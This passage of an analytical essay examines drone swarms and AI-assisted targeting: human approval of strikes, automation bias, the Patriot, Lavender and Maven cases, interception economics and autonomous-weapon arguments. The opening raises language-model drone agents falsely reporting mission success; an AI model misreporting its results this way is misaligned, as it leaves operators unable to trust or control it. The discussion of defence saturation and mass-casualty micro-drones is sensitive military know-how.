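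Donovan, the general who then led the Pentagon's work on drone swarms, wanted operators always to understand what the system is doing. That depends partly on whether the software reports its failures. In the simulations for *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), most language models completed ordinary missions, such as flying to a waypoint, nearly every time. The researchers judged success from flight data and ignored the models' own reports, which may be almost all an operator in the field has to go on.

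A false report of success would reduce lethality as well as control, because an operator who believes a drone has reached its position won't send another.

### Swarmer's small swarms

Ukraine has used swarm software in combat, but with far fewer drones than at Fort Campbell. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, most missions flown with software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer use three drones. Some units have flown eight, and tests have reached 25.

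Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) describes how the operator and drones divide the work, citing Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko. The operator marks an area to search and orders the drones to attack once they have found the target. One drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The others, which can each carry 25 bombs, decide exactly when to drop them. It isn't clear whether the operator sees what the scout has found before giving the order, so it's also unclear who chooses the target.

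The software reduces the crew from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. For a typical group of three drones, that is one person per drone instead of three. Even if the same three people could run eight drones, there would be fewer than three drones per person, far short of one person directing a hundred.

The Wall Street Journal reported these figures from the company and from officers who use its product. The figures show that the missions needed fewer people, but they don't include how many missions hit anything, how many drones were lost or how often the scout was wrong, so they don't show that more targets were destroyed. Euromaidan Press reports that building swarms able to overwhelm enemy positions has been much harder than expected.

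### Hit rates with AI guidance

Most of the Ukrainian claims about accuracy concern terminal guidance. If a pilot loses the video feed 300 metres from a tank, the drone will usually miss, but one that can follow the tank by itself may still hit it.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module called TFL-1. Its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told UNITED24 Media that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds only 10% to the cost. If "effective" means hits per drone, the cost of each hit would fall by 45% to about 73%. Azhnyuk did not give the hit rate without the module. A fourfold increase is possible only if no more than a quarter of drones hit their targets without it, so the fourfold figure probably describes units that faced heavy jamming or had inexperienced pilots.

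RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the module guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres and that all of the first ten test launches hit. Ten launches are too few to establish a hit rate, since a module that hits three times out of four would still have about a 6% chance of hitting all ten. The result also doesn't show how many drones flown by hand would have hit the same targets.

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported the most striking official number, a tenfold increase in successful strikes with AI guidance since the beginning of the year (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). It gave no starting figure, total or count of misses.

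Successes can rise tenfold without any change in accuracy. If Ukrainian units made 200 attacks with guided drones in one month and 100 succeeded, and later made 2,000 attacks and 1,000 succeeded, the hit rate would be 50% both times. Ukraine was buying and using more of these modules in 2026, so wider use could explain much of the tenfold rise. Some of these strikes may also have replaced attacks that pilots would have made by hand.

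In the ministry's test of drones against a moving armoured vehicle, six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. The standard is undemanding, since a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. But the result is good evidence that several companies can make guidance that works, at least on a test range. The ministry published no comparison with drones flown manually all the way to the target.

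All of these numbers come from people with an interest in them. The Fourth Law sells the modules, and the ministry wants to encourage its allies and its own troops. The numbers may still be accurate. Ukrainian units have kept buying the modules, though they have every reason to drop one that doesn't work. It is reasonable to believe that terminal guidance raises hits per drone, especially under jamming, but not to rely on any particular multiple.

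### Where the gains come from

With terminal guidance, the pilot still looks at a screen and marks a vehicle, much as before. The improvement comes mostly from what the drone can do after the vehicle is marked, rather than from the interface.

Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of its long-range Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them (quoted in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If he is right, a small crew could attack many targets without sending the drones any instructions after launch. In the fan-out formula, the time each drone can work alone would be its entire flight.

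The interface affects how many drones a person can direct, but much of what looks like a better interface is autonomy in the machines. Cummings and Mitchell's displays made a difference, and so did the OFFSET software that let a commander order a survey of a building without naming the robots. Such a short order works only because the robots can plan their own routes and avoid obstacles. When the software couldn't choose suitable vehicles, the commanders went back to selecting robots one at a time.

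Better information sharing may also help in a way closer to what Dodd had in mind. One lesson from a US Army exercise in Indiana, Defense One (2025) reports, was that drones perform better the more sensor data they receive from other drones, satellites and soldiers. Defense One gives no figures for this general observation, and most of the data would pass between machines without an operator seeing it.

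Dodd's claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The experiments measured workload, what operators noticed and whether orders were interpreted correctly, while the Ukrainian figures mostly concern autonomy in the drones. None of them compares how many targets the same crew, with the same drones, destroys through two different interfaces. The Pentagon could run that fairly simple experiment with the entries to its own contest. The results would be more useful if they included how many orders to stop took effect, because an interface that helps a crew destroy more targets could still be worse at letting it call off attacks.

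Harm to civilians needs a separate count, because it can rise even when the error rate doesn't. If 2% of the vehicles an operator's drones hit are civilian, an operator who goes from 10 hits a week to 50 will hit one civilian vehicle a week instead of one every five weeks, with no loss of accuracy or care. The rate could also rise or fall. Terminal guidance may prevent a drone that has lost its signal from crashing into a house, but software that looks for its own targets may make mistakes that a pilot wouldn't. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, says that automatic target recognition still produces a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Lee was discussing Russian drones. Ukraine's ministry has not published an error rate for its own drones, or said whether it counts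 a guided drone that destroys the wrong lorry as a successful strike.

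## Whether approving a strike amounts to controlling it

A common safeguard against mistakes in target recognition is to have a person approve each strike. This approval also distinguishes an AI-assisted drone from an autonomous weapon. But people can press an approve button without deciding anything, in which case the software has in effect selected the target.

### What an approval needs

To make a real decision, the person approving a strike needs information that doesn't come from the machine's recommendation. A red box labelled "howitzer, 94%" shows an operator what the software concluded, but not whether it is right. A clear picture of the vehicle would help the operator check. A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. If software flags a man because of whom he phones, and an analyst confirms this from the same phone records, the analyst has added no new evidence.

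The person approving a strike also needs time to use the information and must be able to refuse. A refusal works only if the link is working, the drone can still break off and the commander will accept the decision. In a unit that has promised to hit forty targets by noon, an operator who rejects ten will have to explain those rejections but not the thirty approvals.

Suppose 40 drones find 40 vehicles and will reach them all within two minutes. If one operator must approve every strike, that leaves three seconds for each, which is long enough to read a label and press a button but probably not to check the label against a picture. An operator who insists on 15 seconds per vehicle will get through eight. If the drones are set to hold fire until they receive an answer, they may lose the other 32 targets. If they are set to attack unless the operator objects, they will hit 32 vehicles that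 nobody has looked at.

Three seconds can be enough time to approve a strike. If the vehicles belong to a column that the operator has watched for an hour, the operator made the real decision earlier and only has to confirm that nothing has changed. But three seconds is far too short if the drones found the vehicles a moment ago in an area where civilians are also driving.

### Automation bias and undue distrust

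Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Urging the crew to trust machines less would not have helped, because by the paper's account the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

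Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice. Participants had to tell from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of each aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was wrong about half the time.

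Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate rose from 20% among people with the least background in AI to a peak of 25% among those with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure automation bias directly. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by following advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people defer to a machine than of how much harm deferring does.

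In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

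Both rates seem to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong, so there was no right answer for bad advice to change. The rates were probably higher among people who started with the right answer. Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, but that figure seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the correct advice and had no reason to switch.

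The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often a trained officer will approve a bad target. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while someone approving a strike usually sees the machine's answer first. Each cadet also judged only ten aircraft. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate, so an operator who has just seen 300 correct proposals may check the next one less carefully. But experienced officers may be more careful when lives are at stake than students answering a survey for a little course credit.

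### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Baghdad when the Patriot system classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They also had little independent information. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the electronic friend-or-foe identification system performed very poorly and that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It also found that the Army had trained operators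 to trust the software, which ran largely automatically.

That trust was especially dangerous because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been false. A crew that knew only that the software correctly identified 99.99% of friendly flights would have trusted each alarm far too much. An operator who approves drone strikes in an area full of civilian vehicles has the same problem.

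After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that batteries kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

Radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on an F-18. Commanders had added a human decision to the process, but the officer who made it didn't realise that the order would launch an interceptor.

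Hawley thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require of the crew.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

Software that only proposes targets or helps people analyse them is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because people still have to order the attack. Approving its proposals is much the same task as approving those of a swarm.

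Israel's Lavender system scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number can raise someone's score. In April 2024 the news site +972 published accounts of the system from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was a man.

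Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' accounts, reported that the list at one point included as many as 37,000 people and that the military knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target is a man would catch some of these mistakes, for instance if a woman had been using the phone, but it would not reveal that the software had wrongly classed a man as a fighter.

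The Israeli military denies that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. Under its rules, inclusion in the database cannot be the only basis for treating someone as a target. An analyst must assess the intelligence, another officer must approve the identification, and a commander then decides whether to strike.

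Staff who followed these rules and had enough time would be making real decisions. But the statement mostly describes what the rules require. It doesn't include how long the checks took in practice or how often analysts rejected the software's suggestions.

A Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that vetting a target could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Early in the war, the military reduced the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence it required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another source said that at certain times staff only had to confirm that the target was male. Reports to senior commanders did not distinguish between findings from algorithms and those from people, so commanders could not know which ones needed closer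 checking.

Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The Post's range makes it unlikely that 20 seconds was the norm throughout. But its sources also describe periods when the check was hardly more than the one +972 reported, so both accounts may be accurate for different units or weeks.

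RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that if the reviews were as hurried as reported, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Training can make analysts less prone to automation bias, but it won't help much if superiors have lowered the standard of proof.

### AI-supported targeting in Iran

In its 2026 war against Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven and runs on Palantir software. The system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and presents commanders with options for strikes. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours after the war began on 28 February, and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

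A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this is not the time officers spent on each approval, because many people can examine targets at once and some of the work came before the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that American and Israeli officers had included the opening strike on Iran's leaders in their plan during extensive consultations.

Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American press reports, states that Maven enabled about 20 people to do the work of 2,000. Kahn and colleagues give similar figures, but theirs compare the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps before 2026 with a targeting staff from the 2003 Iraq war. These figures are not evidence of how many people checked targets in Iran.

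Much less is known about the quality of the approvals. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* quoted a US Central Command spokesman as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. None of these accounts gives the number of proposals officers rejected or the time they spent looking at the ones they approved.

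A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that an American cruise missile had probably hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Money.bg reports that the strike relied on outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Satellite pictures show that the school had been separate from the neighboring military site since about 2017.

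In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer sees the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. On the published evidence, though, the main problem was old data, which could equally have misled staff working from paper files. It isn't clear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. If the coordinates were the cause, an officer could have spent a full day reviewing the strike and still wrongly approved it, unless someone also checked a recent image.

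### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to show operators how reliable the machine is, which takes almost no time. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians. The information seems to help people who know how to use it, though the experiment described the adviser's testing in general, not its confidence about a particular aircraft.

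According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs encourage people to verify a machine's output themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A percentage beside a target is therefore probably not enough. An interface could instead hide the software's label until the operator has classified the picture. This should make the operator's judgement more independent, but the operator would have to look properly at every target. The aircraft experiments used this order without comparing it with the reverse, so they don't show how much it helps.

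Slowing down an attack gives people time for such a look. After the loss of the F-18, the US Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific authorisation. The batteries shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but they also fired no more missiles. Hawley writes that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission to fire. Luckily, Hawley adds, no more came.

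An attacker can usually wait longer than that. In the example with 40 vehicles, one operator who spends 15 seconds on each needs ten minutes instead of two. The delay may not matter if the targets are parked howitzers whose crews don't know the drones are there. But if they are rocket launchers that drive off after five minutes, half will escape.

A limit on approvals per person would preserve the speed but require more staff. With at most eight approvals each, five operators could check all 40 vehicles in two minutes, but the force would lose some of its fan-out because each operator would handle fewer vehicles. This calculation doesn't show what the limit should be over a whole shift, when operators get tired, and neither aircraft experiment tested that.

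Training takes no time during the attack, and the cadets' results are encouraging. But Kahn and colleagues can't show that training caused the difference, since people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in other ways. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications, yet similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley blames training that was still too short and a personnel system that reassigned operators before they became proficient. A short introduction to AI might even do harm, if Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

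Logging would slow an attack less than the other safeguards. Software could record what the operator saw, for how long, and what the operator decided. There is little evidence that such records improve decisions, but they could settle disputes like the one over Lavender. They would be more useful if armies also planted false targets in exercises. An operator who approves all 40 targets may have found them all valid or may not have looked at them. If ten of the 40 were ambulances, the approvals would show that the operator was not looking.

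### The comparison with people

Defenders of AI targeting reply that people under fire also make terrible mistakes, so AI should be compared with actual human targeting rather than with an ideal officer who has unlimited time. This is a fair point, since the crew of the Vincennes had a person in charge of every step and still shot down an airliner.

However, the reply needs evidence that AI targeting does less harm, and there isn't much. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy" of a human-led process, but the Post's report includes no figures from the military to support this. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, since other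 things may have changed at the same time, such as the number of strikes or the rules for them, but the investigation found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm.

Even if the software made fewer mistakes than people, that would be a reason to use it, not evidence that the person approving its proposals controls it. Suppose that officers working alone choose a wrong target 10% of the time and the software does so 4% of the time. If officers approve everything the software proposes, the error rate stays at 4% and their approval has no effect. If they catch half the mistakes without rejecting many good targets, the rate falls to about 2%, which would justify the few seconds that approval takes. An army could test which case is closer to the truth by running the same exercise with and without the approvers.

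## The arguments for and against attacking with drone swarms

Fewer targeting mistakes would be one reason to attack with swarms, but armed forces mostly give others. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants to "overwhelm the adversary with unmanned mass" and to send machines where troops would be in danger, according to its *Autonomous Warfare*. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the department aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027, mainly cheap ones that attack once and don't return.

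The military case has several premises. Most of them support having many cheap drones, and fewer support drones that choose their own targets.

### Numbers and cost

Saturation means sending more drones than a defence can deal with at once. Suppose the guns and interceptors around an airfield can engage 30 drones in one attack and stop 80% of those. If 20 drones attack, the defence stops 16 and 4 get through. If 60 attack, it still engages only 30, so it stops 24 and 36 get through. Sending three times as many drones produces nine times as many hits. At $30,000 per drone, the cost of each hit falls from $150,000 to $50,000.

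Until a defence reaches its limit, hits rise only in proportion to the number of drones launched. In ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026), Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute uses a rule of thumb that 10% of drones get through, so twice as many drones would produce twice as many hits. Russia said it shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night in November 2026, its highest figure of the war. It didn't say how many got through, so outsiders can't tell whether its defences were near their limit.

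Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that the rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026, even as Russia broke its own records for air attacks. The rate would have fallen if the growing attacks had saturated Ukraine's defences, so Ukraine's capacity to intercept presumably grew faster than the attacks did.

In October 2026, however, Ukraine stopped only 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones, or 75%. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Neutralizes Nearly 5,000 Russian Shahed Drones in October, General Staff Says* (2026) gives separate rates of 89% for conventional Shaheds and 66% for jet-powered ones. The jet-powered rate was 55% in September, according to UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds* (2026). Speed seems to have hurt the defence more than numbers did, though the two are connected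 because a crew with half the time can engage fewer drones.

The cost argument has also changed during the war. An AIM-120 air-defence missile cost about $960,000 in 2022, according to *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian business site Delo.ua. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, so firing such a missile at one costs the defender far more than the attacker. But Defence24's *Race for the skies* puts the price of a Ukrainian interceptor drone at $1,000 to $2,000, much less than the price of a Shahed.

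Intercepting a drone costs more than the price of one interceptor, because some interceptors miss and the defender also has to pay for detection, crews and maintenance. Delo.ua's *Дешевый дрон не означает дешевое сбитие* gives a hypothetical example. A unit fires 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to bring down 100 jet-powered drones and spends another $400,000 on detection, crews and maintenance, so each interception costs $24,000. If the unit fires the same number of small missiles at $20,000 each, the cost rises to $44,000. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the actual cost of stopping one jet-powered drone ranges from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the means used.

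Cheap drones exhaust a defender who relies on expensive missiles, but perhaps not one with plenty of cheap interceptors. Russia is trying to restore the advantage with jet drones that reach 650 kilometres per hour. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026), Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defence committee, thinks Ukraine can design interceptors to match these drones but will struggle to mass-produce them cheaply. The value of what the drone would have destroyed also matters. Paying $44,000 to save a power station is sensible even if the drone cost less, as long as the money and the interceptors last.

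None of this is good evidence for swarms in the strict sense. CNAS (2024) described the drones in Ukraine as working in "stacks rather than swarms", with several operators coordinating them. Saturation only requires many drones to arrive at nearly the same time, and crews can arrange that by timing their launches. Drones that communicate could do more, such as turning towards a gap the first arrivals find, but the mass attacks of 2026 don't show how much communication would add.

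### When both sides buy more

Defenders can buy more drones too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that when attacker and defender increase their investment in the same proportion, the growth may first favour the attacker and later the defender. They give the example of a border wall, which is far more than twice as useful along the whole border as along half of it, because an invader can walk around the half-length wall.

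Their model of a ground invasion can be adapted to drones. Suppose attacking drones can reach a town by ten routes, each with room for ten drones from each side, and each interceptor stops one attacking drone. The defender doesn't know which routes the attacker will use, so it spreads its interceptors evenly. The attacker fills as many routes as possible. If each side has *x* drones, up to 100, the attacker fills *x*/10 routes and meets *x*/10 interceptors on each, so *x* − *x*²/100 drones get through.

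| Drones on each side | Routes attacked | Interceptors on each route | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender that fully covers a route must stop nearly everything sent along it. With enough investment, it must be able to fully cover every route. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must heavily outnumber the defender on at least one route. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails on every route, but do real damage if it succeeds on one.

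Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, and there is one interceptor per missile, 20 missiles produce 4 hits on average and 200 produce 40. A defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Interceptor drones may do better, because they can coordinate closely, hover in one place and perhaps take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it "plausible but far from certain" that defence against swarms will follow the pattern in the table.

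Early experience with interceptor drones is encouraging for defenders. Ukraine's defence ministry was receiving almost 950 anti-Shahed interceptors a day in December 2025, and the overall interception rate rose over the next three months. This is consistent with the later part of the pattern but doesn't establish it, because Ukraine was also introducing other air defences and the ratio between the two sides' investments may have changed. The jet-powered drones then changed the contest in a way the table doesn't cover, because it only considers larger numbers of the same weapons.

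Simulations suggest that defense against drone swarms depends on tactics and weapon range as well as numbers. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, simulated interceptor swarms that had to stop every attacker. When the attackers could evade, the estimated success rate was 94.6% with ordinary tactics and 96.8% with tactics that treated the attackers as rational opponents. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that, in its model, defenders whose weapons had too short a range did as badly as if the attack were 10 to 100 times larger.

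Complete coverage is also much easier around a warship than across a country. Withington points out that Russia's air defences were never meant to protect all its territory. If interceptors make airfields safe, an attacker may turn to refineries or towns that have none. So even if growth eventually favours the defender at each protected place, it could still leave civilians worse off.

### Jammed links and hunted operators

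A drone that must send a picture and wait for an answer is useless once the enemy has jammed its link, so supporters of autonomy conclude that drones have to act alone. But jamming is a stronger reason to let drones navigate or home in on a marked tank by themselves than to let them choose targets. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says most systems in Ukraine use autonomy to fly through jamming, avoid collisions and steer the final approach, rather than to select targets independently.

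Jamming makes autonomous target selection necessary only when nobody can designate the target in advance and no link will survive long enough to do it later. This may be true of a howitzer that moves after every few shots, but not of a bridge that a commander has chosen before launch. Mobile targets like the howitzer are valuable, so the argument from jamming has some merit, but it applies to far fewer attacks than the general claim suggests.

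Jamming also counts against swarms to some extent. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, notes that an enemy can disrupt the links between the drones as well as the link to the operator. Drones that fly separately have no links to each other to disrupt. A swarm can switch frequencies or vary how it communicates, but this adds complexity.

The argument from operator losses rests on the danger drone pilots face at the front. Russia's elite Rubikon unit hunts Ukrainian drone pilots, and one Ukrainian operator quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) said that pilots, unlike drones, are not easy to replace. Ukrainian crews hunt Russian operators too, according to RFE/RL's *Drone Attacks Even The Odds For Ukrainian Frontline Units*. Pilots have to stay near the front to keep a stable connection, as UNIAN's *Піхота з дронами* explains.

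The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and that frontline units have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have. That brigade's losses are an extreme case, but the shortage of soldiers is widespread. Mykhailo Fedorov said as defence minister that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield".

Fedorov's nearer goal was to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy to come later. Remote control would protect operators as well as autonomy would, and they would still choose the targets. In late 2025, remotely controlled Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days. But an operator who moves back depends on a longer link, which the enemy has more chances to jam. Jamming and operator losses together therefore make a stronger case for autonomy than either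 does alone.

Swarms would put fewer operators in danger but make each one a more valuable target. If one person directs 30 drones, killing that person may stop all 30. Kallenborn counts this as an incentive for full autonomy. A force could also train a second operator to take over, but this would reduce the labour saved.

The computer scientist Russell (2022), who has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2013, is not convinced that robot armies would spare soldiers. If they did, Russell writes, countries could settle wars by playing tiddlywinks. Wars actually end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. This is a good argument against expecting bloodless wars, but it doesn't answer a Ukrainian brigade's more immediate concern with keeping its own pilots alive.

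### What opponents will do, and what civilians might gain

Some experts argue that the United States should not accept a blanket ban on fully autonomous weapons, because the country would be at a disadvantage if Russia and China used them. Kreps (2021) reported this argument in *Democratizing Harm*, when such use was still mostly a prediction. Since then, a Russian drone has reportedly chosen its own target in Zaporizhzhia. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia hit Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

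An opponent's use of AI-enabled drone swarms doesn't show that a country would benefit from using them too. A country needs interceptors and jammers to stop incoming drones. It may also want to bomb the factory that makes them, but people can choose that target in advance. The argument for matching an opponent is more convincing when the two sides' drones fight each other directly, because a side that waits for human approval may lose its drones before it gets an answer.

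A country might also want autonomous swarms to deter others from using theirs. Kallenborn thinks they would be a poor deterrent because an enemy has so many possible defences against them. Russell recalls that President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries, in the belief that cheap weapons of mass destruction would make the United States less safe. But giving up autonomy in drones could weaken an army much more than giving up biological weapons, because drones destroy military targets in Ukraine every day, while germs are of limited use against protected troops.

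The last premise is that better recognition would spare civilians. American and British delegations have argued in Geneva that automating target identification can make attacks more precise. Kallenborn lists six arguments by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, including that a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, has no fear or anger to distort its judgement, and can combine more information faster than a person can.

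Kallenborn replies that some of these advantages matter only if the robot's judgement is nearly as good as a person's, which it was not in 2020. Software has since become much better at recognising objects, but recognising a rifle is not enough to tell whether the person holding it is a farmer or a soldier, or whether a soldier is too badly wounded to fight.

Russell's objection would apply even to excellent software. The claim that autonomy spares civilians assumes that forces will use autonomous weapons about as often as piloted drones, and in similar places. An army that carries out many more strikes can hit more civilians even if its error rate falls. But if it uses the drones instead of shelling a village, fewer civilians may die. The effect on civilians therefore depends on what the swarm replaces, not only on how well it recognizes targets.

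### Killing that needs few people

An army that wants to kill a hundred thousand people with rifles needs many soldiers, some of whom may refuse. Russell argues that autonomous weapons remove this limit because nobody has to supervise each one. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) called this property scalability, meaning that the user can increase the weapons' effect just by having more of them.

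Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. An attacker could program them to kill only men and boys of certain ages, or only members of one ethnic group, while leaving buildings intact. Casualties could rise from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold like the one between conventional and nuclear war.

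This was speculative when Russell wrote it. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), a fully autonomous quadcopter then had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its computer and battery, but special chips could shrink it to a few centimetres.

The experience of drone pilots supports part of Russell's argument. In the Kyiv Independent's *'You try not to look at the face'*, the former pilot Dmytro Havinskyi describes a rule of never looking at a Russian soldier's face before killing him. Another former pilot, Serhii, believes he killed about 130 people and sometimes compares that with the 300 or 400 who live in his home village. Both say a screen makes killing easier to bear. So distance already weakens restraint, but these men knew what they had done. With a large autonomous swarm, perhaps nobody would see most of the deaths.

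One objection is that human reluctance to kill has never been a reliable protection, since ordinary soldiers have carried out massacres. Another is that a few people can already destroy a city. A single aircraft dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, which killed at least 70,000 civilians by Kallenborn's figures. But small drones don't require the resources and expertise that limit nuclear weapons to a few states. People would still have to build, ship and charge a million drones, but they need not know what the drones are for, so they would have less reason to refuse than a soldier ordered to shoot.

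Defences might help. Russell himself mentioned electromagnetic weapons and a "cloud of counter-drones" in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning, counter-drones would work best where they can cover every approach. People walking around a city are about the hardest target to cover.

### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

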